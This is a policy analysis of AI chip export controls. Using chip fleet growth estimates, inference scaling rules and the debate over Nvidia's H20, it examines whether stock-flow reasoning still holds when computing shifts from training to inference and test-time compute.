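# Stock and flow in AI chip controls: does the reasoning hold for inference and test-time compute?

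## Training, inference and the controls on AI chips

Controls on AI chips are government rules that limit who may buy, make or import the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence models. The United States introduced the most important of them in October 2022, with China as the main target, and has widened them several times since. Most of these rules restrict new supply, so chips already installed in data centres keep working. Analysts borrow two terms from economics to describe this difference: the stock is all the AI chips in working use at a given time, and the flow is what production, import and smuggling add in a given period.

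How much it matters to limit the flow of new chips depends on what people can do with the stock they already have, and therefore on what the chips are used for. When the first rules appeared, policy discussion centred on training, the process that creates a model. Since then, developers have learned to get better answers from a finished model by using more computing power each time they run it.

### What the chips do

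An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Most designs descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was used mainly to draw images on screens until researchers began training neural networks on it in earnest, around 2010 to 2012. A buyer mostly needs to know four things about a chip: its arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth (how fast it can read that memory) and the speed of its links to neighbouring chips. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can perform roughly $10^{15}$ operations per second in the number format common in training. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* measures fleets of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), a unit that compares chips by peak arithmetic speed and leaves out memory speed and networking.

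A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a program that applies them to text. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, sets those numbers. The model predicts the next word at each point in a huge body of text, and after each batch of text the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct words slightly more likely. In later stages, developers train the model to follow instructions, or reward it for solving problems.

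Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The parameters stay fixed, and the chips calculate the answer one word or word fragment at a time. Training can also involve inference, because a developer who rewards a model for good solutions must first run it to get some attempts.

A large pre-training run needs thousands of chips. An American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ operations. A single H100 at top speed would need about 3,200 years for a run of that size. Finishing in 100 days would take about 11,600 of them, and in practice two or three times as many, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data. The chips must also be close together and connected by fast links. Each chip processes its own share of the text, but all of them need the same updated parameters before the next step, so they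 exchange corrections many thousands of times during a run, and one slow link delays all the other chips.

The chips have also had to be new, or at least newly bought. Sastry, Heim and colleagues report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the computing used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing that a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or more. At the first rate, training runs grow sixteenfold in two years. Better chips account for a factor of two at most, and developers achieved the remaining factor of at least eight by spending more and building larger clusters. On that trend, a year after a developer stopped buying chips, the leading training runs would be four times the size of its own. Without better algorithms, it could match them only by running its old chips four times as long.

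Running a model uses chips differently from training one. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. Serving millions of users takes thousands because the operator runs many copies in parallel, but little data has to pass between the copies.

### Test-time compute

Suppose a group of chips runs a model that answers one question at a time, taking one second for each. The operator then lets the model spend a minute reasoning through each question, writing out intermediate steps, checking them and abandoning the ones that fail. This requires no retraining or new hardware, but each answer takes sixty times as much chip time, so the chips produce 60 answers an hour instead of 3,600. If the longer reasoning solves problems that the one-second replies got wrong, the operator gets better answers from the same chips, but fewer of them.

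This extra inference on a single task is called test-time compute. Longer reasoning is one form. An operator can also have the model attempt a problem many times and pick the best attempt, or have several copies work on it together. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it runs, notes that such methods sometimes cost about as much as a small training run.

Training and inference can therefore substitute for each other to some degree. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that a smaller model that writes more, or makes many attempts, can sometimes match a larger one that writes less. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues that regulators who use compute to track what an AI system can do should count inference as well as training. It adds that training a model to use long reasoning well can take very little compute for the improvement it brings. How far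 inference can substitute for training is an empirical question, and more time to reason does not make every weak model strong.

### What the controls restrict

A country can buy AI chips or make them, and supply controls work on both routes. The simplest controls restrict the sale of finished chips and of computers that contain them. Others restrict the machines that make chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* recounts how the United States brought the Netherlands and Japan, home to important makers of that equipment, into these controls. A third group applies to foundries, which manufacture chips to other firms' designs. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest American rule, explains that a foundry must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip unless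 it can show otherwise. A separate category covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip's package. A factory that can make the processor still needs HBM to finish a competitive product.

The American rules began with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send China chips above set limits of arithmetic speed and link speed, with a presumption that the bureau would refuse most applications. A revision in October 2023 dropped the link speed test, as the National Law Review reported, and added one of arithmetic performance relative to chip size. The bureau said it made the change because chips below the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily).

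Neither version limited memory bandwidth, although it often decides how fast a chip can generate text. The tests suited a world in which training was the use to worry about. Officials had more than training in mind, though, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) refers to China's "development and deployment" of AI models. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered some remote use of chips in third countries. This is a different kind of measure, an access control, which restricts who may use a chip after it is installed.

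### Why governments chose chips

AI has three technical ingredients: data, algorithms and computing. Data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the American government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object, and the capacity one person is using is unavailable to anyone else.

Their case for chips as a point of control rests on four properties. Large clusters are detectable, because one with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Chips are quantifiable, because an official can count them and look up their speed. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Finally, very few firms make them. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML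 was the only maker of the lithography machines that TSMC depended on, and Nvidia designed more than 90 percent of data-centre GPUs.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives a less flattering explanation. Export-control agencies already knew how to write thresholds, license shipments and audit facilities, and chips fitted that routine. On this account, a single number for computing became the shorthand for advanced AI partly because it was convenient to enforce, while researchers were still disputing how much computing alone explained. The two explanations are compatible, but the second points to a risk that officials will keep a measure they chose for convenience after the technology has changed.

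Two of the four properties also weaken once chips have been sold and the work is inference. One is excludability, because whoever has a chip controls who can use it. Before export that is the seller, whom a government can command, and afterwards it is the buyer. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing and AI policy, says in Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, that a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip that has left the country is far harder to control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that export controls rest on the assumption that buyers' use of chips can be verified after the sale, but provide no way to verify it.

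Inference can also be harder to detect than training. A frontier training run is hard to hide, but Sastry and colleagues concede that running a few copies of a model takes so little computing power that finding the machines would be extremely difficult. Inference on a national scale is easier to detect because it fills large data centres, as training does.

### Two aims

People who defend chip controls have two different purposes in mind, and evidence that a control serves one may say little about the other.

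The relative aim is to keep a rival behind. Three weeks before the first rules, Sullivan (2022) gave the best-known statement of this aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, saying that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Sullivan used "relative" for the older policy he was abandoning, which was to stay a couple of generations ahead. Both policies are relative in the sense used here, because both measure success by the gap between two countries.

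The absolute aim is to keep a particular dangerous capability out of someone's reach, however far ahead anyone else is. The 2022 rule also has this aim. The bureau's stated reasons for it included the design and testing of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply a simple model that separates the two. Let $i$ be the money an actor invests in training. Hardware prices, $f_h$, turn that money into a number of operations, and algorithms, $f_a$, turn the operations into performance $p$:

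$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance. This also helps the largest investors, so they can stay ahead while everyone advances.

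A supply control reduces the number of operations a rival can get for its money. Suppose it holds the rival to one eighth of the leader's computing. If both sides have the same algorithms, the rival stays behind for as long as that ratio lasts, which meets the relative aim of keeping it behind the leader. The control only delays the rival in reaching a fixed level of capability, so it meets the absolute aim only for a time. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing needed to reach the same image-recognition accuracy halved every nine months. At that pace, a rival with an eighth of the computing reaches the leader's present capability after three halvings, or 27 months. The value of this delay depends on how the leader uses it, for instance whether it builds defences in time.

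*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of governance through devices built into chips, presents this as fairly manageable. Actors with more computing will probably stay more capable, so it may be enough to govern the frontier as it advances rather than defend a fixed threshold indefinitely. That works where the stronger model can protect against the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues think this is plausible in cybersecurity, where an advanced model could find software flaws before attackers do, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They also point out that a lead matters less as performance approaches a ceiling, and that when a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without training it. A shortage of chips then limits only how much a rival can run it.

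With inference, the two aims differ even more in how much limits on new chips can help. A group that wants one pathogen design from a capable model may need to run only a few copies for a short time, and hardly any plausible limit on new chips would prevent that. But a country that wants AI systems to do the work of millions of engineers needs a large amount of computing, so the size and growth rate of its chip fleet matter a great deal.

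Inference was the larger use of AI chips long before test-time compute became important. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from around 2021 in which Google put inference at 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning, and Amazon's cloud division put it at 90 percent of its workload. Most of that computing went into serving more people with search, speech recognition and translation. Adding chips let companies handle proportionally more queries but did not improve the answers. Now extra inference can also improve the answers, and commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the change. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20*, named after a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, calls for stronger export controls because inference has become a driver of progress in AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint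 and proposes that governments also control access to inference. Both start from the question of what happens to the case for restricting new chips if most computing goes into running models.

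## How stock-flow reasoning works, and the argument that inference changes it

Stock-flow reasoning begins with bookkeeping. The chips in use next year are the chips in use this year, minus those their owners retire, plus those they add:

$$S_{t+1} = (1-r)\,S_t + F_t$$

$S_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $r$ is the share of it that goes out of service during the year, and $F_t$ is the flow. A supply control reduces $F_t$ but does not change $S_t$. It may even lower $r$, since owners who cannot replace their old chips have a reason to keep them running.

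The equation holds for any durable good, but its implications depend on how large the flow is relative to the stock. Houses last for generations, so a ban on building new ones would barely change the number of houses for years. AI chips are close to the opposite case, because sales have grown so fast that most of the stock is nearly new.

### How fast the stock grows

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 totaled about 20 million H100e. Of this, about 16 million was in operation if buyers take three months to install a chip after the sale, or about 12 million if they take six. The stock had tripled during the year, so two thirds of it was less than a year old.

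Estimates of the growth rate have since come down. Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated from quarterly data that sales had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (90 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1). That period includes 2023, when demand for Nvidia's H100 surged after the release of ChatGPT and sales grew about sixfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, starts the trend in 2024 and gives growth of 2.5-fold a year, a doubling every nine months. Growth may still be slowing, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say the evidence for this is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a gap between two generations of chips, since Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's accounts up to July 2026 contained no sales of its newest design, Rubin.

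When the flow grows by a factor $g$ every year, the stock ends up growing by the same factor. If nobody retires a chip, the share of the stock that is less than a year old is then $1 - 1/g$. This is 60 percent at 2.5-fold growth and 70 percent at 3.3-fold. (The true share is slightly higher, because sales grew faster in earlier years and left fewer old chips behind.)

If one country lost all access to new chips while everyone else's purchases kept the world total growing 2.5-fold a year, it would still have the chips it had before. But its share of the world's stock would fall to 40 percent of its former level after one year and 16 percent after two. At 3.3-fold growth, the figures would be 30 percent and 9 percent. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, counting the chips China makes itself, and 72 percent in the United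 States. At 2.5-fold growth, a complete cut-off would reduce China's share from 10 percent to 4 percent in one year and to less than 2 percent in two.

No actual control comes close to that. China has its own chip industry, and Epoch AI's sales estimates include about 800,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025, or roughly half a million H100e. If a control halves a country's flow instead of stopping it, the country's share of the world's stock falls to 70 percent of its former level after one year and 58 percent after two, and then approaches half. Its own stock still grows 3.6-fold in those two years, so the control can achieve the relative aim but fail at the absolute one.

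Retirement hardly affects the world total. Epoch AI assumes that a typical chip lasts three to six years, and if the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, only about 6 percent of it would be more than three years old. Retirement matters much more for a holder cut off from new chips, because its whole fleet ages together. If a fifth of the remaining chips go out of service each year, about half the fleet is left after three years. Even then, growth elsewhere reduces the holder's share of the world total more than retirement does. After one year, the share falls to 40 percent of its former level without retirements and 32 percent with them.

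### Who uses the chips already installed

A developer can also get more computing power without new chips by taking over some that others are using, and the leading developers have a lot of room to do this. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100e, Anthropic probably more than a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together that is less than 4 million, or 20 to 30 percent of the chips in operation. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and Meta a tenth, but their frontier AI laboratories share those chips with other parts of the business, such as the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. All five developers combined probably used less than half of the world's total. The rest runs smaller developers' models, open-weight models, image generators, and software for biology and robotics,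 among other things.

Chips do move between users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of a second, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic more computing power without adding to the world's stock.

This reserve would not last long, though, if the developers kept growing at their recent pace. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's computing power at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that, so it has roughly quadrupled each year. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If all sales of new chips had stopped then, and the two companies had kept quadrupling their computing power each year by taking over existing chips, they would have needed every AI chip in the world within 14 to 16 months.

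The same figures look different to someone with the absolute aim, because China's total is not small. China has about a tenth of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, which would be 2 million. That is more than OpenAI had at the time for all its research, training and inference, although China's chips belong to many owners and some are poorly connected.

Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American companies, so an access control that binds them covers most of the stock, wherever their customers are, but not chips that a Chinese company owns and runs in China.

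### Weighting chips by the work they do

All these figures measure only arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a chip's H100e rating is the number of 8-bit operations per second on its specification sheet, divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion. Pre-training makes fairly good use of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so the rating is a reasonable guide to what a fleet can train. It is a poorer guide to inference, where memory bandwidth is often the limit.

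Nvidia's H20 is an extreme case. Nvidia designed it to stay under the American limits on arithmetic, and Epoch AI's sales data count it as only 0.15 H100e. But it has more memory than the H100, and that memory is faster, at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.4. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 can generate text 20 percent faster than an H100 when it handles only a few requests at once. On that task, it does eight times the work its rating suggests. The roughly 960,000 H20s in the data for 2024 count as 144,000 H100e, but for this kind of text generation they would match more than a million H100s.

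Let $q$ stand for the work that new chips do on a given task, per H100e, relative to the chips already installed. If $q$ is 1, the H100e count is a fair measure of what the new chips add. With no retirements, the effective stock grows in a year by a factor of $1 + q(g-1)$, and the newest chips' share of it is

$$\frac{q(g-1)}{1+q(g-1)}$$

The table gives the percentage of the effective stock that is less than a year old.

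| $q$ | 2.5-fold yearly growth | 3.3-fold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 1 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 75% | 82% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% |

A holder that goes a year without new chips loses these same percentages of its share of the world's effective stock. At 2.5-fold growth, it keeps 57 percent of its former share if $q$ is 0.5 and 12 percent if $q$ is 5. Much of the dispute about inference is therefore about whether $q$ is above or below 1. A stockpile loses value more slowly for inference than for training if $q$ is below 1, and faster if $q$ is above 1.

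Recent measurements suggest that $q$ is above 1. The index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li combined this index with sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If both figures describe the whole stock, $q$ was about 2.25.

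### The case that inference favours the stock

Venkat Somala, a former staff member of the congressional committee on the Chinese Communist Party who now writes for Epoch AI, has defended the view that $q$ is low. In *Ban the H20*, a 2025 guest essay for ChinaTalk, he argued that the United States had built its controls to slow pre-training in China just as progress was moving to inference.

He gives three reasons for expecting that move. Reasoning models depend on test-time compute, and their output can serve as training data for the next model. Agents use tools such as web search to work through many steps on their own, so they run for longer than a model answering a single query. Finally, AI systems that do AI research need compute for both their reasoning and their experiments, so a laboratory with more inference capacity can explore more ideas at once. An early lead in inference might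 then compound, because each discovery would make the automated researchers better at finding the next.

Somala then argues that the chips China already had were well suited to inference. To produce each new word, a chip has to read the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far, which gets longer with every word. This reading takes more time than the arithmetic. By his figures, chips use about 10 percent of their peak arithmetic speed when they generate text, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. Newer chips improve inference less than their H100e ratings suggest, because arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold. He concludes that a chip one generation old might deliver 60 to 70 percent of the inference performance of a current one. Chinese companies bought large numbers of Nvidia's A100, A800 and H800 chips in 2022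 and 2023, and on this account those chips would remain useful for inference long after they were obsolete for training.

On these numbers, a chip with three times the arithmetic speed and 1.6 times the bandwidth of its predecessor counts for three times as many H100e. If bandwidth is the only limit, it does 1.6 times the work, so $q$ is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. That is less than a quarter of the value that Li's figures imply.

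Somala also thinks the layout of China's chips matters less for inference than for training. Many Chinese firms bought chips in a 2023 rush to build language models, then gave up on their models. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really separate groups of chips, often in different places. These separate groups are poorly suited to training a frontier model, but each can run its own copies of a finished one. Open-weight models make this easier because the firms don't need to build their own.

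More efficient software lets the same hardware run more inference. Somala estimates that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could run its R1 model for about a twenty-seventh of the cost of OpenAI's o1. He reasons that even if controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States, a thirtyfold advantage in efficiency would let it run about twice as much inference.

This is the weakest step in the argument. It assumes that China keeps the advantage to itself, but DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could adopt them. If both sides use a technique, the ratio between them stays the same. A cost difference between two products can also reflect model size or the seller's profit margin. If the aim is to limit China's absolute capability, however, the full thirtyfold gain on a frozen stock of chips matters, even if others have it too.

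Somala acknowledges that better software can also change $q$. One of DeepSeek's techniques reduces the stored record of the text by more than 90 percent. With short and medium-length texts, this shifts the limit on speed from memory back towards arithmetic, where new chips have their largest advantage, so the technique speeds up new chips more than old ones. Somala expects old chips to stay competitive on very long texts, which are common in reasoning and agents' work, because the record remains large enough there for memory to be the limit.

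Somala estimates that export controls usually take one to two years to have an effect, because buyers stock up in advance and hardware stays in service. For example, Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the first American limits, and Chinese companies had stockpiled it by the time the United States banned it in October 2023, so they could keep developing frontier models with it after the ban. Somala expects the lag to be longer for inference hardware because old chips lose less of their value. He therefore wanted the United States to ban the H20 immediately, before China could accumulate more of them.

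The stock-flow model gives a rough estimate of how much longer the lag becomes. Suppose the stock grows 2.5-fold a year and each year's new chips have the same $q$ relative to the chips before them. When $q$ is 1, a holder cut off from supply loses half its share of the effective stock in nine months. With Somala's implied value of 0.53, this takes 14 months, so by his argument the lag is about five months longer, measured by the country's share of the world's capacity. With a $q$ of 2.25, the holder loses half its share in less than six months, and inference shortens the lag.

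The H20 ban that Somala recommends is itself a supply control. It would achieve little if the chips China already has were enough for the inference that matters, so his argument is better read as a reason to restrict supply early than as a reason to stop restricting it. He also counts Chinese chips in China's favour, reporting that Huawei's Ascend 910C can reach 60 percent of an H100's inference performance. But chips that Huawei has yet to make are flow, and controls on chipmaking equipment and memory are meant to limit them.

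A commenter on the ChinaTalk essay gives an argument for allowing inference chip exports to China. If inference will make up 90 percent or more of computing demand, a ban leaves that market to Chinese chipmakers, who can spend the revenue on developing training chips. But the commenter adds that chips sold for inference can also help with training. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, and these chips can produce those attempts.

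### Five premises and two aims

The argument that inference makes the installed stock decisive, and new supply less so, rests on five premises:

1. Computing, and the gains in capability that come from it, are moving from pre-training to inference.
2. Older chips run models nearly as well as new ones.
3. Chips stay in service for years.
4. Chips used for inference need not be in one place.
5. The chips already held can supply the inference that matters.

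Somala argues for the first four. He does not claim that China's existing chips were enough, and his wish to stop further sales suggests that he thought they were not.

How many of these premises have to be true depends on the aim. A group that wants a single pathogen design has an absolute aim. If it already has some chips and a suitable open-weight model, the chips need not be nearly as good as new ones. As long as the model fits in memory, chips that run at a fifth of the speed of new ones finish the same job in five times as long. They have to last only until the job is done, and if the job is small, they may all fit in one room. The conclusion then requires only that running a model is enough to get the capability and that the group's chips can run it for long enough.

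The argument depends more on its other premises when the task is larger. If a country wants AI agents to do the work of millions of engineers, the speed of the old chips determines how many agents it can run, and their service life determines how long it can run them. It also matters whether chips scattered across different sites can contribute, since one site may not be large enough.

For the relative aim, durable and capable old chips are not enough. In the example of the country cut off from supply, no chip ever fails, yet the country loses 60 percent of its share in a year. It still loses 43 percent if new chips do only half the work their ratings suggest. It could hold its share only if new chips added almost nothing to the leader's capacity. The claim that new supply no longer decides who leads therefore depends mainly on a strong version of the last premise, which is that more inference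 brings little benefit beyond some amount and that the rival already has enough chips to reach that amount.

A more modest claim is that supply controls take longer to weaken a rival's inference than its training. This requires that old chips lose value more slowly when running models than when training them, but not that the rival's chips be enough for everything that matters. The claim's importance for policy depends on how far progress is really moving to inference.

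## How much computing is moving to inference, and to which kind

The premise that progress is moving from pre-training to inference is partly about how chip time is used and partly about where better performance comes from. Both parts depend on what counts as inference. Chips do the same kind of calculation when they answer customers' questions as when they generate practice attempts for a model in training. But the practice attempts help make the next model, so a shift towards generating them has different consequences for controls on new chips than a shift towards answering customers.

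### Ways to spend more on one task

Longer reasoning is the simplest form of test-time compute. Each step depends on the ones before it, so the operator cannot divide the steps among separate machines. Long reasoning also needs chips with plenty of fast memory, because the stored record of the text grows with every token (a word or word fragment).

The model can also attempt the same problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in fifty attempts. The operator still has to find the right attempt, which software tests or a proof checker can do with little computation. Without a checker, the operator can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model is usually wrong. The attempts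 can run on any chips with enough memory for the model, because they don't exchange data until the operator selects an answer. One chip can also work on many attempts at once, using each read of the parameters for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more than it does for one long chain of reasoning.

Search selects among unfinished answers. The model proposes several next steps, a program estimates how promising each one is, and the model continues from the best. This saves the computing needed to finish unpromising attempts, but it requires a good way to judge incomplete work. The chips also have to send results back constantly so that the program can choose which partial answer to extend. They send little data, but a slow connection delays every round.

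In a team of agents, several copies of a model divide a task, send each other text and use tools such as a web browser. Their messages are tiny compared with the corrections that chips exchange in pre-training. But each agent needs its own record kept in memory, sometimes for hours. The tools mostly run on ordinary processors, and AI chips can sit idle in the meantime unless the operator gives them other work.

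### What extra inference is worth

The best-known exchange rate between inference and pre-training comes from an Oxford philosopher, Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. Drawing on earlier work, including a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, he estimated that ten times more inference on a task often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. He condensed this into a rule of thumb. If $C$ is the number of operations in pre-training and $m$ is the factor by which the operator increases inference, the model performs like one with a pre-training run of $C_{\text{eff}}$ operations, where

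$$\log_{10} C_{\text{eff}} = \log_{10} C + 0.7\,\log_{10} m$$

Using ten times as much inference compute then has about the same effect as using five times as much pre-training compute. Ord gives the example of a model pre-trained with $10^{24}$ operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US executive order. If its operator uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. That is equivalent to pre-training with about $6 \times 10^{26}$ operations, which Ord rounds to $10^{27}$. At the two ends of his range, the result would be $10^{26}$ or $10^{28}$.

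Whether this saves computing depends on how many answers the operator needs. A $10^{24}$ model would have about 90 billion parameters if its developer followed the standard rule for balancing size against data. It performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a normal answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. The boosted answer takes 1.8 × 10¹⁸, or five hours of H100 time at a tenth of peak speed. Training the $10^{27}$ model would take about 80,000 years of H100 time at 40 percent of peak, so for a single hard question, the extra inference uses far less computing. But the extra inference is repeated for every boosted answer, and after about 550 million of them, the small model has used as many operations as the large training run. A hundred million people who each ask one question a day would reach that total in less than six days.

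The rule also has a limit. The October 2025 revision of *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) adds that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, so Ord's own example, at four orders of magnitude, may lie beyond that limit. He thinks developers are raising the limit, and points out that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computing as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. However, these are two different models, so the comparison does not show that either one keeps improving over the whole range.

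Newer data support the exchange rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped published test results by the model's training compute and the number of tokens it wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about $10^{25}$ operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70 percent. Models with a tenth of the training needed 1.6 million. That is 14 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, so inference substitutes for training slightly better than Ord's rule predicts. Ruiloba Portilla instead reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would match the rule almost exactly. Token counts also overstate the extra computing, because a model with less training is usually smaller and needs less computing per token. If it is a third of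 the size, fourteen times the tokens take less than five times the computing.

In the same data, scores level off as token use rises for models released in every half-year period. Newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the tests they can use more tokens before the gains stop, but the gain from extra tokens has not risen consistently. Each curve compares different models, so some of the levelling off may come from weak models that write at length. The analysis also leaves out methods that make repeated attempts and select among them, which can keep improving results for longer when there is a way to check the answers.

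Ord expects extra inference to help most on tasks whose solutions a computer can verify, such as mathematics and programming, and on tasks that take people long, methodical thought. But a more thoroughly trained model may benefit even more on such tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on the harder tests. This is weak evidence, because each estimate comes from only two settings of one model, but it suggests that a less thoroughly trained model cannot catch up on the hardest problems by thinking for longer.

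### Inference that goes into training

Ord distinguishes inference at deployment, which serves a user's request, from inference during training, which produces material for a model to learn from. Each request at deployment requires more compute, whereas the developer runs the inference for training once and the improvement stays in the model's parameters.

His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Its model estimated which moves were good and who was winning. Before each move, a search program ran the model thousands of times on possible continuations to find a better move than the model's first guess. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved model. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program had a playing strength of 5,185 on the Elo scale,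 where the best humans are in the low 3,000s. Because of the inference used in training, the final model reached 3,055, the level of a professional, even without search. Inference at deployment added another 2,130 points.

Language models learn from their own attempts mainly through reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer wants a model to get better at repairing software. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, writing thousands of tokens each time. A grader then scores the attempts, for instance by running tests on the repaired program and giving 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In one common method, the training program subtracts the group's average from each score:

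$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The chips that generate text then receive the new parameters, and the next step begins. Because these chips need new parameters only between steps, they are easier to place away from the chips that do the updating.

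Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and learning from it takes about six, so the update can involve more arithmetic than the attempts. But the attempts usually take more chip time, because chips generate text far below their peak speed. If chips run at Somala's 10 percent of peak for generation and, say, 40 percent for training, generation takes 57 percent of the time. That share rises when the training program skips updates, which it can do when all 16 attempts at a problem pass or all 16 fail, because every $A_i$ is then zero. If that happens with half the problems, generation takes 73 percent of the time. Using a language model as the grader adds more inference.

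These figures are illustrative, but estimates of training costs rest on the same reasoning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15 to 35 percent of peak performance in pre-training and 5 to 20 percent in reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. According to press reports that Ord cites, xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it trained Grok 4.

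AlphaGo Zero learned to give quick answers that matched its own slow reasoning, then reasoned again from that higher level. The full cycle may not work as well for language, and Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had yet visibly succeeded with it. Trying it has become cheaper, though. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of tests falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or 27 without one outlying group. Some of that fall comes from better algorithms, which also help people with old chips.

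### How developers divide their computing

No leading developer publishes the chip-hours it uses for each activity, so the best figures are in dollars. Denain and Wu compare spending on final training runs, which produce the released models, with total spending on computing for research and development. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their totals when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each run's size, the chips' likely utilisation and rental prices.

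Epoch AI based its figures for Anthropic's 2025 spending on The Information, a technology news site, which reported the cost of training directly. Epoch AI inferred the cost of serving customers from Anthropic's revenue and profit margin. Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing gives a firmer total of $8.945 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). An estimate in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the share of that total spent on serving customers at less than a third.

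| Developer and period | Spending on computing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion on research and development, of which 9.6% on final training runs | Both figures estimated (Denain and Wu) |
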